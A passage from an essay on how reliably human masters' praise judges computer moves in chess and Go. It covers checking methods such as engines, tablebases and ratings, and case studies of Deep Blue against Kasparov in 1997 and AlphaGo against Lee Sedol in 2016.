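# How well human taste judges machine play in chess and Go, and how audiences respond to engine games

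## What is being judged, and how a verdict can be checked

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no chance or hidden information. Computer programs now play both better than any human, and masters have spent decades commenting on the programs' moves. They call some moves beautiful or creative and others ugly, pointless or mistaken. The best-known example is probably move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the Korean master Lee Sedol in 2016. One would expect these judgements to be evidence of something, since the people making them have devoted their lives to the game.

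When a master in the commentary room calls a machine's move beautiful, it is not obvious how much more confident a listener who cannot read the position should become that the move was good. To work that out, we need a way to check the move that does not rely on the master, and we need to know how often masters praise bad moves.

People often confuse four things when they talk about games: whether a move is praised, whether it works, how strong the player is, and how much the audience enjoys the game. Strong players make bad moves, and beginners find good ones by chance. An audience may well enjoy a game full of errors more than a correct one.

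### Engines, ratings and sacrifices

In chess, each side starts with sixteen pieces and tries to trap the enemy king. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent.

An engine is a program that chooses moves in such a game. Most engines look ahead by generating possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, then assigning a number to the position at the end of each line. This number, called the evaluation, estimates who stands better. Older chess engines calculated it from rules that programmers wrote by hand. Many newer ones use a neural network, often trained through self-play, in which the program learns from games against itself. Chess engines usually give the evaluation in pawns, so +1.3 means White has an advantage worth roughly a pawn and a third, although in the strongest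 modern engines the unit no longer matches the material on the board very closely. Go engines and some chess engines give a probability of winning instead. Both kinds of evaluation change as the engine looks further ahead.

Strength is measured by results against other players, usually as an Elo rating. Only the difference between two ratings has meaning. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the formula predicts an average score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points therefore predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points predicts 76%. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) gives a rating of about 13,489 for a network of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, on the scale of KataGo's own self-play. The highest rating any human has reached on the international chess federation's list is 2882.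 These two ratings can't be compared, because they come from separate pools of players. Elo ratings also don't measure the quality of individual moves.

A sacrifice is a move that gives up material on purpose. In chess, a player may offer a piece to open lines against the enemy king; in Go, a player may let the opponent capture a few stones in order to take something bigger elsewhere. The attacking master Rudolf Spielmann divided chess sacrifices into sham ones, where the player soon regains the material or forces checkmate, and real ones, where the player must carry on for a long time with less material and trust that the attack or the better position will make up for it. Either kind is sound if it works against the best reply. Many sacrifices are unsound, such as the Jerome Gambit, a brief fad of the late nineteenth century in which White gives up two pieces within the first five moves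 for two pawns and a chase after the king. White regains one of the pieces, but a calm defender still ends up ahead in material. People presumably played it because a defender who panics can lose quickly.

Some chess tournaments award a brilliancy prize for the most beautiful game, separate from the prize for winning the tournament. At New York in 1927, José Raúl Capablanca won both the $2,000 first prize and the first brilliancy prize of a further $125. In written commentary, the nearest equivalent is a pair of exclamation marks after a move. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (Zaidi and Guerzhoy, 2024) found that people use those marks to reward something more than the best move on the board. Praise for a move can therefore differ from the move's quality, and the size of that difference can be measured.

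### The game result

The oldest way to check a verdict is to see who won. The result is public and takes no computer to establish, but it is very weak evidence about any one move because it depends on everything both players did during the game.

Two leading chess engines give a feel for the noise. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero met over 100 games in the final of the eighteenth season of TCEC, a championship for engines, with Leela as the holder of the title. According to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Stockfish won convincingly, by 53.5 to 46.5, with 23 wins against 16. The other 61 games were therefore draws. By the Elo formula that score corresponds to a lead of about 24 points. Somebody who had seen one decisive game from the match, picked at random, would have had a 41% chance of seeing the loser of the match win it. Even the full hundred games settle less than one might think: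 if each of the 39 decisive games had been a coin toss, a margin of seven wins or more would turn up about one time in three. (Real games are not independent tosses, so this is a rough guide.)

Individual moves are even harder to judge from a game's result. Viktor Korchnoi, playing White, had a winning ending against Ruslan Ponomariov in 2001, but he won only after several errors on both sides, according to Lichess' *Op1*, a 2025 article in which the free chess site describes a large new tablebase. The errors can be identified with a tablebase because it is a computer's complete list of the correct results in positions with few pieces. Players can also fail to win a winning position, as when Michael Adams and Hannes Stefansson drew a game in 2023 from a position that was a win for White.

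A praised sacrifice that wins the game may have been sound, or the opponent may have missed the refutation. The score sheet is the same in both cases.

### A later and stronger engine

One can instead use a checking engine, a later and stronger program, to measure how much the move lost compared with the best alternative. This works for any position in any recorded game, and it judges the move separately from any later blunders. Most of the modern evidence about machine moves comes from this method.

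The engine's answer is still an estimate, and the best way to test such estimates is to try engines on positions whose correct answer is known. Husna and Müller did this for Go, using 22 endgame puzzles from a mathematical book on the game. White can win each puzzle by half a point with perfect play, and many have only one or two correct moves. KataGo's strong network found a correct move in 58% of the puzzles without any look-ahead, and in 74% with a small search of 100 positions. As they doubled the search ten times, to more than 100,000 positions, the success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle KataGo chose the winning move after a moderate search but a losing one after a longer search. In another it put nearly all of its search into a losing move and never rated the only winning move's chances as high as 40%.

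They also had KataGo play against an exact solver, a program that never makes a mistake in these positions. On the easier set, which came from perfectly played endings, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games.

These percentages should not be carried over to ordinary games, because the puzzles consist of many small, separate battles in which half a point decides the result, and their composers meant them to be hard. A master's praise usually concerns a move with far more at stake, and an engine's verdict is much more reliable when it finds a large difference there. But the results do show that a stronger search does not always bring the evaluation closer to the truth. Husna and Müller recall an earlier example from the African seed-sowing game awari. When researchers solved it completely, they found that the two top programs, which people had thought almost perfect, had chosen a correct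 move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

Chess engines have similar trouble in some positions. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) measures the errors both engines make in solved endings. In a composed position from ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases*, for example, an engine running at full speed rates Black as slightly better and shuffles its pieces, although the tablebase lists the position as a win.

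Engines and human players may also judge moves by different standards. Go players often think in points, and call a move slack if it gives a few away. KataGo seemed to select mainly for moves that win, whatever the margin. On one set of puzzle positions where a single move was locally worth the most, the strong network found a winning move every time, but the most valuable one only 73% of the time. If move quality means how much of the correct result a move keeps, all those winning moves are equally good. A master who calls one of them slack may be right that it gives away points but wrong to think it hurts the result.

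A checking engine's verdict is most trustworthy when the difference it reports is large, when the verdict stays the same as the search grows, and when engines of different design give the same verdict. Agreement between engines is weaker evidence when their designs are related. KataGo extends the method of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, so a favorable KataGo verdict on an AlphaGo move is somewhat weaker evidence than one from an unrelated program.

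### Solved positions

For a few chess positions, a program can calculate the verdict instead of estimating it. To build a tablebase of these verdicts, the program starts from every checkmate with a given set of pieces and works backwards. It marks the positions from which a player can give mate in one move, then the positions where the opponent cannot avoid those, and continues until it finds no new positions. The remaining positions are draws. The results are exact, apart from the effect of rules such as the one that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which turns some very long wins into draws.

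Complete tablebases exist for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by almost a hundred, to about 3.8 × 10^16. Lichess has announced a partial eight-piece tablebase, which takes up 63 tebibytes and covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way. These make up 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games. Lichess describes the full set as not on the horizon. The programmer who writes as syzygy has written software that could in principle build it on normal hardware. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a post on a forum for chess programmers, he says he does not expect the full set before the end of 2030.

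The moves people most want to check can almost never be checked against an exact solution. Chess starts with 32 pieces, and most of the moves people admire are played while too many are still on the board for the position to be solved. In Go, exact solvers exist only for small boards and specially structured endgames.

Even when a verdict can be checked exactly, the check can take a long time. In a famous ending from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black could keep the draw only with 66...Bh1, retreating the bishop into the corner. Commentators give the move two exclamation marks. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years to establish convincingly that no other move draws. A special-purpose program from 2012 was the first that could prove this, and the new tablebase gives the same result.

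### Four outcomes and a ratio

A master can praise or dislike a move, and one of these checks can show it to be good or bad, so there are four possible outcomes. Most moves get no comment, and a proper count has to include them. The comparison is meaningful only if the verdict comes before the check. A commentator who already knows who won, or can see an engine's evaluation, is partly repeating the check.

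The reliability of masters' praise can then be defined as the share of good moves they praise divided by the share of bad moves they praise. A ratio of 1 would mean that they are as likely to praise a bad move as a good one, so their praise carries no information about quality.

In an example with invented numbers, masters look at 1,000 moves, half strong and half weak, and praise 30% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak ones.

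| Invented figures | Strong moves | Weak moves |
|---|---|---|
| Praised | 150 | 50 |
| Not praised | 350 | 450 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

The ratio is 30% divided by 10%, or 3, so praise triples the odds that a move is strong. The odds go from even to three to one, which raises the listener's confidence from 50% to 75%. Silence lowers it only to 44%.

When a master's praise triples the odds that a move is strong, the resulting probability depends heavily on how many of the player's moves are strong to begin with. If only 20% are strong, praise raises the probability to 43%, so a praised move is still more likely weak than strong. If the player is an engine far above human level and 90% of its moves are strong, praise raises the probability only to about 96%, so it adds little. Suppose that dislike is equally informative and cuts the odds to a third. A move by this engine that the master dislikes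 is then still strong three times out of four. A competent judge will therefore often be wrong when disapproving of a much stronger player's moves, and repeated errors of this kind do not show that the judge's taste is worthless.

Someone also has to set a cutoff between strong and weak moves, such as a given percentage-point loss in the engine's winning probability. The cutoff should be fixed before anyone looks at the verdicts, because changing it changes the ratio.

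Famous moves cannot be used to estimate the ratio, because they became famous for being striking, and that happens mostly when a beautiful move wins or a ridiculed move turns out to be right. Few people write articles about an ugly move that was simply bad. In the invented table, suppose that books and videos retell one in ten of the 150 praised strong moves, but only one in fifty of the 50 praised weak ones. A reader then meets fifteen successes for each failure, when the true proportion is three to one. Adding more famous games does not help, because they are selected in the same way. Estimating a rate would require positions chosen without regard to what happened in them, and judges who know neither the result nor the evaluation. If the record is good enough, a famous case can still show how a particular verdict came about and how later analysis confirmed or revised it.

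## Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997: depth read into a machine's moves

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games in New York against Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and most experts expected him to score four points or more again. He lost 3½–2½. In each of two games, people drew large conclusions from a single move about how far ahead the machine could calculate, and some of those conclusions can now be checked against later analysis.

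*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), a report on the match by two computer scientists, describes the setting. IBM put the machine's speed at roughly 200 million positions per second. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full time on its chess knowledge since the previous August. The games took place on the 35th floor of a Manhattan office building, and up to 500 people, most of whom had paid $25, watched on screens in an auditorium at ground level. Grandmaster Yasser Seirawan and international masters Maurice Ashley and Mike Valvo explained the moves there, with the commercial engine Fritz running on the middle screen.

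Schaeffer and Plaat write that some of the commentators, the audience and the press tended to praise Kasparov's play and find flaws in Deep Blue's. They were glad to have Valvo, who knew computer chess, as a counterweight. Praise for Deep Blue at the match therefore counts for a little more than it would from a neutral crowd.

### The rook move in game 1

Kasparov won the first game as White. By move 44 he had two pawns side by side, each two squares from becoming a queen. Deep Blue moved a rook to White's back row, 44...Rd1 (the dots mark a move by Black), which did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov pushed one of them and the game ended.

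The explanation most people now give for this move comes from Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers. The statistician Nate Silver interviewed him for his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. Klint Finley reported in *Wired* that, according to Campbell, the machine had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random. The Verge Today's *Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue’s historic win over chess champ Kasparov* quotes Campbell as saying that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue." He gave a slightly different account in a radio report carried by UALR Public Radio (2014), saying that the program was working on a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then switched at the last second to a completely different one. The two accounts are compatible if the program chose a move at random when its search failed to produce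 one. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* adds that the programmers fixed the bug before game 2.

There is decent evidence for the fault, from someone in a position to know, but how Kasparov interpreted the move is much less certain. In a University of Houston radio essay, Andy Boyd quotes Nate Silver's claim that Kasparov concluded that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence." On this account, Kasparov mistook a malfunction for a plan too deep for him to follow, and this shook him before the second game began.

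There are reasons to be careful with this story. Schaeffer and Plaat, writing in the year of the match, do not mention the rook move when they describe game 1. They say Deep Blue played just as Kasparov had expected, and that afterwards nearly everyone predicted a rout. A passage from Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* (2017), transcribed by Leto in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, a thread on a forum for chess programmers, also fits the story badly. In it, Kasparov remembers wondering during game 2 how "the time-wasting computer from game one" could be playing so well. That is an odd way to describe an opponent whose depth had already frightened him. But he published those words five years after the bug became public, so knowing about it may have influenced his account.

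Some retellings confuse the two games. Time describes the move from game 2 that made Kasparov suspect cheating, then says it may have been the glitch. Finley's article applies a remark by Seirawan about "defending while ahead" to the faulty move, 44...Rd1, but Deep Blue was hopelessly behind when it played that move, so the remark only makes sense for game 2.

The rook move did little damage because Deep Blue was already losing. Campbell said any chess expert in the audience could see that it would lose in the long run. Schaeffer and Plaat report that, according to analysis after the game, Deep Blue could have drawn earlier, once the queens had come off the board.

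### The quiet moves in game 2

Deep Blue had White in the second game, and Kasparov chose a closed opening because computers were thought to be weak in such positions. After 35 moves material was level, but Kasparov's pieces were cramped and his pawns on the left side of the board were weak. White's queen could move to b6 and start capturing them.

Programs of that period were notorious for taking any material they could, and strong players used this to bait them. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reprints notes on the game by the English grandmaster John Nunn, which explain what was wrong with the queen raid. White wins two pawns, but while the queen is away Black pushes a pawn from e5 to e4. This opens a diagonal for Black's bishop, which now points at White's king, and frees e5 for the black queen. White is ahead in material but now has to worry about being attacked.

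Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns with 36.axb5 rather than trying to win pawns, then played 37.Be4, which put its bishop directly in front of the pawn that Black needed to advance. The bishop move captured nothing and threatened little, but it left Black with no useful plan and gave White ample time to bring in the queen and rook. Nunn called it a cruel move and noted that most computers, including Fritz and Hiarcs, immediately chose to win material. He wondered whether Deep Blue had looked very deeply or whether somebody had programmed something subtle.

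Schaeffer and Plaat attribute Deep Blue's choice of 37.Be4 over a queen move mostly to deep search. A chess program searches a few moves ahead, then a little further, carrying the best move so far from one pass to the next. Deep Blue's best move was at first the queen move. On a later pass, its score dropped well below the expected value (it "failed low"), so the program took extra time to look for an alternative. It spent about fifteen minutes on 37.Be4, instead of the usual three. Its search reached far enough to show that the queen move would win material but give Kasparov a lot in return, while the bishop move kept the gains without the drawbacks. Schaeffer and Plaat did marvel at how well the program's evaluation weighed pawns against position, but their account doesn't require the machine to have had a feeling for danger.

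Benjamin, who worked for the Deep Blue team, told the press conference that they had seen a beautiful game of "chess", not "computer chess". Many people with no stake in the team's success agreed. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that few people would have picked White as the computer, and that most grandmasters would have been thrilled to play such a game. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, quoted in Amin's *Machines That Play (Post Deep Blue)*, wrote that Deep Blue had won "Brilliantly. Creatively. Humanly." Shortly after the match, Kasparov himself credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger" and said the moment might deserve a Nobel Prize.

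The audience did not grow fond of Deep Blue, and both cheered and booed its team when they came out after game 5.

### The resignation

Kasparov resigned game 2 with material still level, after Deep Blue, playing White, attacked his queen with a rook (45.Ra6). The one active try he could see was to give up his bishop, move his queen to e3 and start checking White's exposed king. If the king can never escape such checks, the position repeats and the game is drawn by perpetual check.

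Kasparov did not work out the perpetual check. In the passages that Leto copied, he explains that computers excel at long sequences of checks, and that after Deep Blue had played so powerfully, he found it inconceivable that it would allow a draw this way when it had simple ways to prevent one. His adviser Frederic Friedel reported much the same at the time: "The computer had played so well I didn't even consider it." Seirawan sympathized, saying that a player who has been told that his opponent examines 200 million positions a second has to assume that it has seen a perpetual check three or four moves long.

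Deep Blue missed the full drawing line, which Schaeffer and Plaat put slightly beyond its search horizon, the point at which it stopped looking ahead. White could have exchanged queens on move 45, leaving Black with nothing to give check with. One move earlier, Deep Blue had also moved its king out of check toward the middle of the board, when the natural retreat was toward the corner. Kasparov writes that he barely noticed.

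People following the game on the internet found the draw overnight with the help of engines, and the next day Kasparov's team had to tell him. He says he stopped dead on Fifth Avenue with his hands on his head. He had never resigned a drawn position before. The Independent reported that during game 3 C.J. Tan, a member of IBM's team, came on stage to say that they had now run Deep Blue on the queen move, and that after several minutes it had evaluated the move as a draw.

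Resigning gained Kasparov nothing in points, because it guaranteed him zero and 45...Qe3 could not have scored less. He says he wanted to keep some dignity, save energy for the next game and get as far from the board as possible. Those reasons seem good only to someone who has already decided that the position is lost, and Kasparov had decided that largely because of what he believed about his opponent.

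### What later engines make of the game

The final position has twenty pieces on the board, far too many for a tablebase to confirm that it is a draw. In 2007 a player using the engine Rybka reported a line in which White escapes the checks and keeps attacking. Ten years later MikeGL, in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, used Stockfish 8 to find a better defense for Black in that line, which holds with an evaluation of exactly 0.00. Another poster insisted throughout the thread that White wins, but did not convince the others. The position is probably a draw, since Deep Blue's own search and a much later engine both reached that result.

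Other engines have also chosen the two praised moves. Albert Silver says that Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, the top engines of 2015, all choose 36.axb5. In another forum thread, *Deep Blue*, Dann Corbit reports an older, very long engine run that searched about 28 billion positions and chose 37.Be4, evaluated at +0.82. Kasparov reports that his laptop's engine comes to prefer 37.Be4 in less than ten seconds.

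Engine analysis indicates that the queen move was not a blunder. Komodo 8 gives White +0.84 after 36.axb5 and +0.97 after 36.Qb6, provided White follows up with the same bishop move to e4. In the line Nunn criticized, the only mistake is blindly taking the second pawn, and White is winning if he plays the queen to c6 instead. Kasparov's laptop likewise rates the queen move he had expected as nearly equal to 37.Be4.

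In *Hi... I'm working on engine research*, FireDragon761138 (2025) grades every move of the game. This is one hobbyist's run at ten million positions per move, which Deep Blue would have searched in a twentieth of a second. The output is labelled Stockfish, but the poster says it comes from a stand-in that rates Deep Blue's play lower than Stockfish does. Small differences in the evaluations mean little, so the table lists only the moves that shifted the evaluation by three quarters of a pawn or more, plus the two praised moves. All evaluations are in pawns from White's side.

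| Move played | By | Engine's choice | After engine's choice | After move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.Qf1 | Deep Blue | 28.a5 | +1.05 | +0.21 |
| 28...Ne8 | Kasparov | 28...a5 | +0.27 | +1.03 |
| 32...Bf8 | Kasparov | 32...a5 | +0.49 | +1.24 |
| 36.axb5 | Deep Blue | the same | +0.94 | +0.94 |
| 37.Be4 | Deep Blue | the same | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| 37...Rxa2 | Kasparov | 37...Bc7 | +1.18 | +2.15 |
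| 39...Rc7 | Kasparov | 39...Qd8 | +1.99 | +3.11 |
| 43...Qb6+ | Kasparov | 43...Qe7 | +2.83 | +3.64 |
| 45.Ra6 | Deep Blue | 45.Qxb6 | +2.69 | +0.84 |

By this reckoning, Deep Blue lost most of its advantage on move 28 and immediately regained it. After 37.Be4 it was clearly better but not yet winning. Kasparov's poor replies over the next few moves gave it a winning position, but it then lost nearly all of its advantage with the rook move that made him resign. The evaluations suggest that the famous bishop move was good, but that the game as a whole was less steady than the slow squeeze the masters had admired.

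### The accusation and the apology

In the auditorium after game 3, Kasparov said repeatedly that he knew how computers played, and suggested that human players might have been making moves for Deep Blue. He said that only the best players in the world could find 37.Be4, yet the same machine had then missed an easy draw. Asked directly about human intervention, he compared it to Diego Maradona's goal against England in 1986, which Maradona scored with his own hand and attributed to the hand of God.

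The argument that two different players made the two moves is reasonable, but it wrongly assumes that a player who can find the bishop move must also be able to see the draw. Schaeffer and Plaat pointed out that the reasons for the bishop move lay inside Deep Blue's search horizon and the perpetual check lay a few half-moves outside it, so one machine could easily find the move and miss the draw. They added that Kasparov had missed the draw too, so perhaps it wasn't so easy to see.

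Campbell said he was livid. IBM turned down a rematch and retired the machine, which convinced some people that it had something to hide. Kasparov had asked for the logs, the machine's record of its calculations, and according to The Conversation, IBM held back the detailed ones until after it had decommissioned Deep Blue. In 2015, Benjamin wrote in the comments beneath Albert Silver's article that IBM had given him copies of the logs in 1997 and eventually put them on its website. He said IBM hadn't hurried because nobody cared except "a bunch of conspiracy theorists", and he asked why it should have to prove a negative. Another commenter quotes Benjamin as saying that the logs show every move as the program's first choice just before it was played, and objects that IBM could have edited them.

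IBM's logs could not settle the matter for anyone who thought IBM had forged them, but later engines provided better evidence. In *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov writes that within five years commercial engines on ordinary servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves and improve on some of the ones that had looked human. This removes the only reason he had given for suspecting interference, that no machine could have found such moves, though it doesn't prove that nobody interfered in 1997. He says he was wrong and owes the Deep Blue team an apology.

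Kasparov still thinks it strange, though no longer inconceivable, that a machine with such powers of calculation missed the perpetual check. He also still complains that IBM kept Deep Blue's games hidden from him. He writes that his play and his reactions would have been completely different if he had seen it make even one move like 37.Be4 before the match.

### Was the praise deserved?

One could reply that everyone's taste was sound in game 2. The quiet moves were as excellent as the grandmasters said, and Kasparov went wrong only in concluding that a machine capable of playing them could not overlook a draw.

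This is mostly right. Nunn's notes are the best evidence for it, because he preferred the bishop move when the commercial engines he could consult rated the pawns higher, and stronger engines have since chosen it too. He knew who had won, so his verdict wasn't independent of the result, but he was certainly not copying a computer. If all masters' praise were like this, it would be a good guide to which moves are sound.

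However, people believed that 37.Be4 was far better than the alternative, when it was at most slightly better. Kasparov now says that if he had defended properly, game 2 would have counted only as a very impressive game for a machine. His collapse made the move look stronger than it was. Words like "human" and "sense of danger" were guesses about how the machine chose the move, and Schaeffer and Plaat's account of its long search suggests a simpler process.

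Finding a good quiet move is some evidence that a player will find others. It is much weaker evidence that the player has calculated a particular series of checks to the end, which depends on how many moves ahead it looked in that position. Kasparov treated Deep Blue's quiet move as if it settled whether the machine had calculated the checks. He is fairly clear that he did so because his opponent was a machine, and he writes that he is sure he would never have resigned like that against a human in the same position.

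## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016: four moves and what became of the verdicts

In March 2016, Lee Sedol played five games of Go in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, and lost 4–1. Lee had won 18 international titles and held the top professional rank, 9 dan. The only professional AlphaGo had beaten before was Fan Hui, the 2 dan European champion, who had lost 5–0 the previous October. After game 4, Lee recalled that he had expected to win 5–0 or maybe 4–1, according to WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016).

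Masters commented live on every game. They came to admire AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 and Lee's move 78 in game 4. They thought AlphaGo had blundered at move 167 of game 2, and many were baffled by its play from move 87 of game 4 onward. Stronger engines and human analysis have since shown which of these reactions were right.

### Enough Go to follow the moves

A player's territory is the empty points they have walled off. Building a wall takes the fewest stones near the edge of the board, because the edge itself forms part of the wall. Stones farther from the edge enclose little at first but help in later fights over the open middle, and players call this help influence. Lines are counted from the edge, and the traditional rule of thumb is that stones on the third line make territory and stones on the fourth make influence.

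A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side toward the center. The opponent usually extends along the edge and takes some territory there, while the attacker builds a wall facing the center. This is often a fair trade against a stone on the third line. If the stone is on the fourth line, the attacker has to play on the fifth and gives the opponent a wider strip of territory, which players in 2016 thought gave away too much.

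A wedge is a stone placed in the gap between two enemy stones, threatening to cut them apart. It is risky because a stone is captured once the opponent fills every empty point next to it. An atari is a move that leaves an enemy stone with only one such point, threatening to capture it on the next turn.

In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. White received 7½ points in this match for moving second, and the half point ruled out draws.

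AlphaGo combined a search with two neural networks: a policy network that suggested moves and a value network that estimated the probability of winning from a given position. According to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo*, DeepMind first trained the system to imitate strong human players, using about 30 million moves from their games, and then improved it through self-play. The search explored lines of play one at a time, concentrating on moves that the policy network rated highly or that had scored well in earlier lines. It therefore gave little attention to moves that the policy network rated as very unlikely.

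### Game 2, move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, and its 37th move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, against a white stone near the right edge. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional, was commentating on DeepMind's English broadcast. According to a Go player who watched it and later wrote in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, because he assumed that whoever was entering the moves had clicked on the wrong point.

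Opinions soon changed. Redmond later called the move creative and unique. Fan Hui, who was in Seoul, at first found it odd, then told a reporter that he had never seen a human play it and kept repeating the word "beautiful". Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply (Bailey, 2017, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*). An Younggil, an 8-dan professional who reviewed the games for the website Go Game Guru, was less enthusiastic. He called the shoulder hit rare and intriguing and Lee's answer exquisite, but reserved "brilliant" for AlphaGo's moves 151, 157 and 159, which hardly anyone talks about now.

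Fan Hui had been advising DeepMind since his own defeat, so he was not a neutral judge. Redmond is a better witness because his first reaction was clearly unfavorable.

AlphaGo reportedly put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in ten thousand. The figure is best treated as rough, since one source that repeats it, letranconghung's fan page *Move 37*, puts the stone on the wrong point. The figure also doesn't measure how good the move was, because a network trained to imitate people gives a low probability to anything people rarely do, including most terrible moves.

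Analysis with KataGo contradicts Redmond's first reaction and largely supports his second. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), from AI Sensei, a site that reviews games with KataGo, reports that the engine would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. *What was so great about Move 37*, by KataGo's main developer, says that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search.

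The figure of one in ten thousand estimates how often people would play the move, while one in four comes from a network that learned from games against itself, and so is closer to an estimate of how often a strong engine would play it. The difference therefore doesn't show that engines now understand something AlphaGo barely grasped, but it does suggest that the move was strange mainly by the standards of human habit. The developer also doubts that the move took deep calculation. He says there were no critical tactics to solve and the likely continuations were easy to see. The hard part was judging whether the resulting shapes would be worth having fifty or a hundred moves later.

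He is more modest about how much the move mattered. KataGo's evaluation hardly changes during move 37 and the two or three moves that follow. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. Another commenter says that stronger engines rate the move as very good but not the best available. So the masters who came to accept the move were right that it was sound, but the popular idea that it won the game has little support.

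How far to trust KataGo here depends on the type of position. Its developer says that engines are strongest when many moves are plausible and small advantages build up slowly, and weakest in sharp fights that require exact calculation. Top professionals still sometimes out-calculate the best engines in such fights. Move 37 belongs to the first type, so KataGo's evaluation of it should be reliable. KataGo is clearly stronger than any human, though the gap is not enormous. In 2026 the Korean champion Shin Jinseo beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz, in *Go Lives*, describes as roughly one extra move at the start of the game.

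Later professional play would be another kind of evidence. One world champion told DeepMind (2017) that AlphaGo had made players feel that no move was impossible any more, but that claim is about AlphaGo's games in general and is weak evidence about this particular move.

### Game 2, move 167

Much later in the same game, AlphaGo played a move that seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. Commentators said it looked like a blatant mistake. Lee resigned 44 moves later. An Younggil suggested that when AlphaGo plays a move that looks slack, "perhaps it should more accurately be viewed as a declaration of victory".

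This is because AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its probability of winning and ignored the margin. One of its creators gave the example of a choice between a move that leads to a 20-point win with 80% probability and a move that leads to a 1½-point win with 99% probability. AlphaGo plays the second, which a human counting territory sees as throwing away 18½ points.

A simple model shows when the two aims conflict. Suppose the final margin follows a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, both in points. The probability of winning is then Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so it depends only on the ratio of the average lead to the standard deviation. An average lead of 20 points wins 80% of the time if the standard deviation is about 24 points, and an average lead of 1½ points wins 99% of the time if it is about 0.6.

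| Invented situation | Average margin m | Spread s | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, keeps fighting | +5 | 4 | 89% |
| Ahead, gives up 2 points for safety | +3 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Behind, plays normally | −5 | 4 | 11% |
| Behind, gives up 2 points to complicate | −7 | 8 | 19% |

A player should be willing to give up points to reduce uncertainty when ahead and to increase it when behind. Human professionals know this and often simplify when they are winning, but AlphaGo would give up more points for safety than any professional would consider.

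Some slack moves also have a simpler explanation. If ten moves all win with near certainty, a program that evaluates only the probability of winning will rate them almost equally, even if one gains more points. KataGo's choices in Husna and Müller's puzzles fit this pattern.

The commentators could not easily have applied any of this during the game, because they did not know the score. Move 167 was harmless if AlphaGo was already winning comfortably, but it might have been a real error if the game was close. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said afterwards that AlphaGo had been confident from about the midpoint, when the professionals could not tell who was ahead. A viewer posting in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* tuned in at around move 150 and heard Kim Myungwan, a 9-dan professional on the American Go Association's broadcast, say that Lee had made no mistakes,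 except perhaps in not starting one fight. Lee said he had never felt ahead.

The result and AlphaGo's own confidence are the main evidence that move 167 did no harm, though a check by a later engine would be stronger evidence. The move did no harm if it kept the win, even if a better move was available. It very probably did keep the win, since Lee never got back into the game.

### Game 4, move 78

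Lee was 3–0 down and had already lost the match. As White in game 4, he took territory along the edges, let AlphaGo build a large sphere of influence in the upper part of the board, and then tried to break it up from inside. Redmond told his co-commentator, Garlock, that Lee had been attempting this strategy since game 2 and that this was the first time it worked, though for a long while it seemed to be failing again. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* puts AlphaGo's lead in the middle of the game at roughly ten points, a large margin at this level.

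Lee then played a wedge at L11, between two black stones in the center. AlphaGo answered at K10, Lee's surrounded stones eventually broke out, and AlphaGo resigned at move 180. Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan professional, called the wedge a divine move and said he had not seen it coming. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) quotes Redmond as saying it was "really brilliant — and enabled him to win". Reporters gave Lee a standing ovation at the press conference, according to beSUCCESS. All this praise came from people who knew that Lee had won or could see that the game had turned.

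Doubts began the same day. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, apetresc (2016) asked on a Go forum whether the wedge works if Black replies at L10. That move, directly below the wedge stone, puts it in atari. White can fight on by threatening weak points in Black's position farther left. An Younggil posted a line in which Black answers each threat and then protects the last cutting point, leaving White without enough gain.

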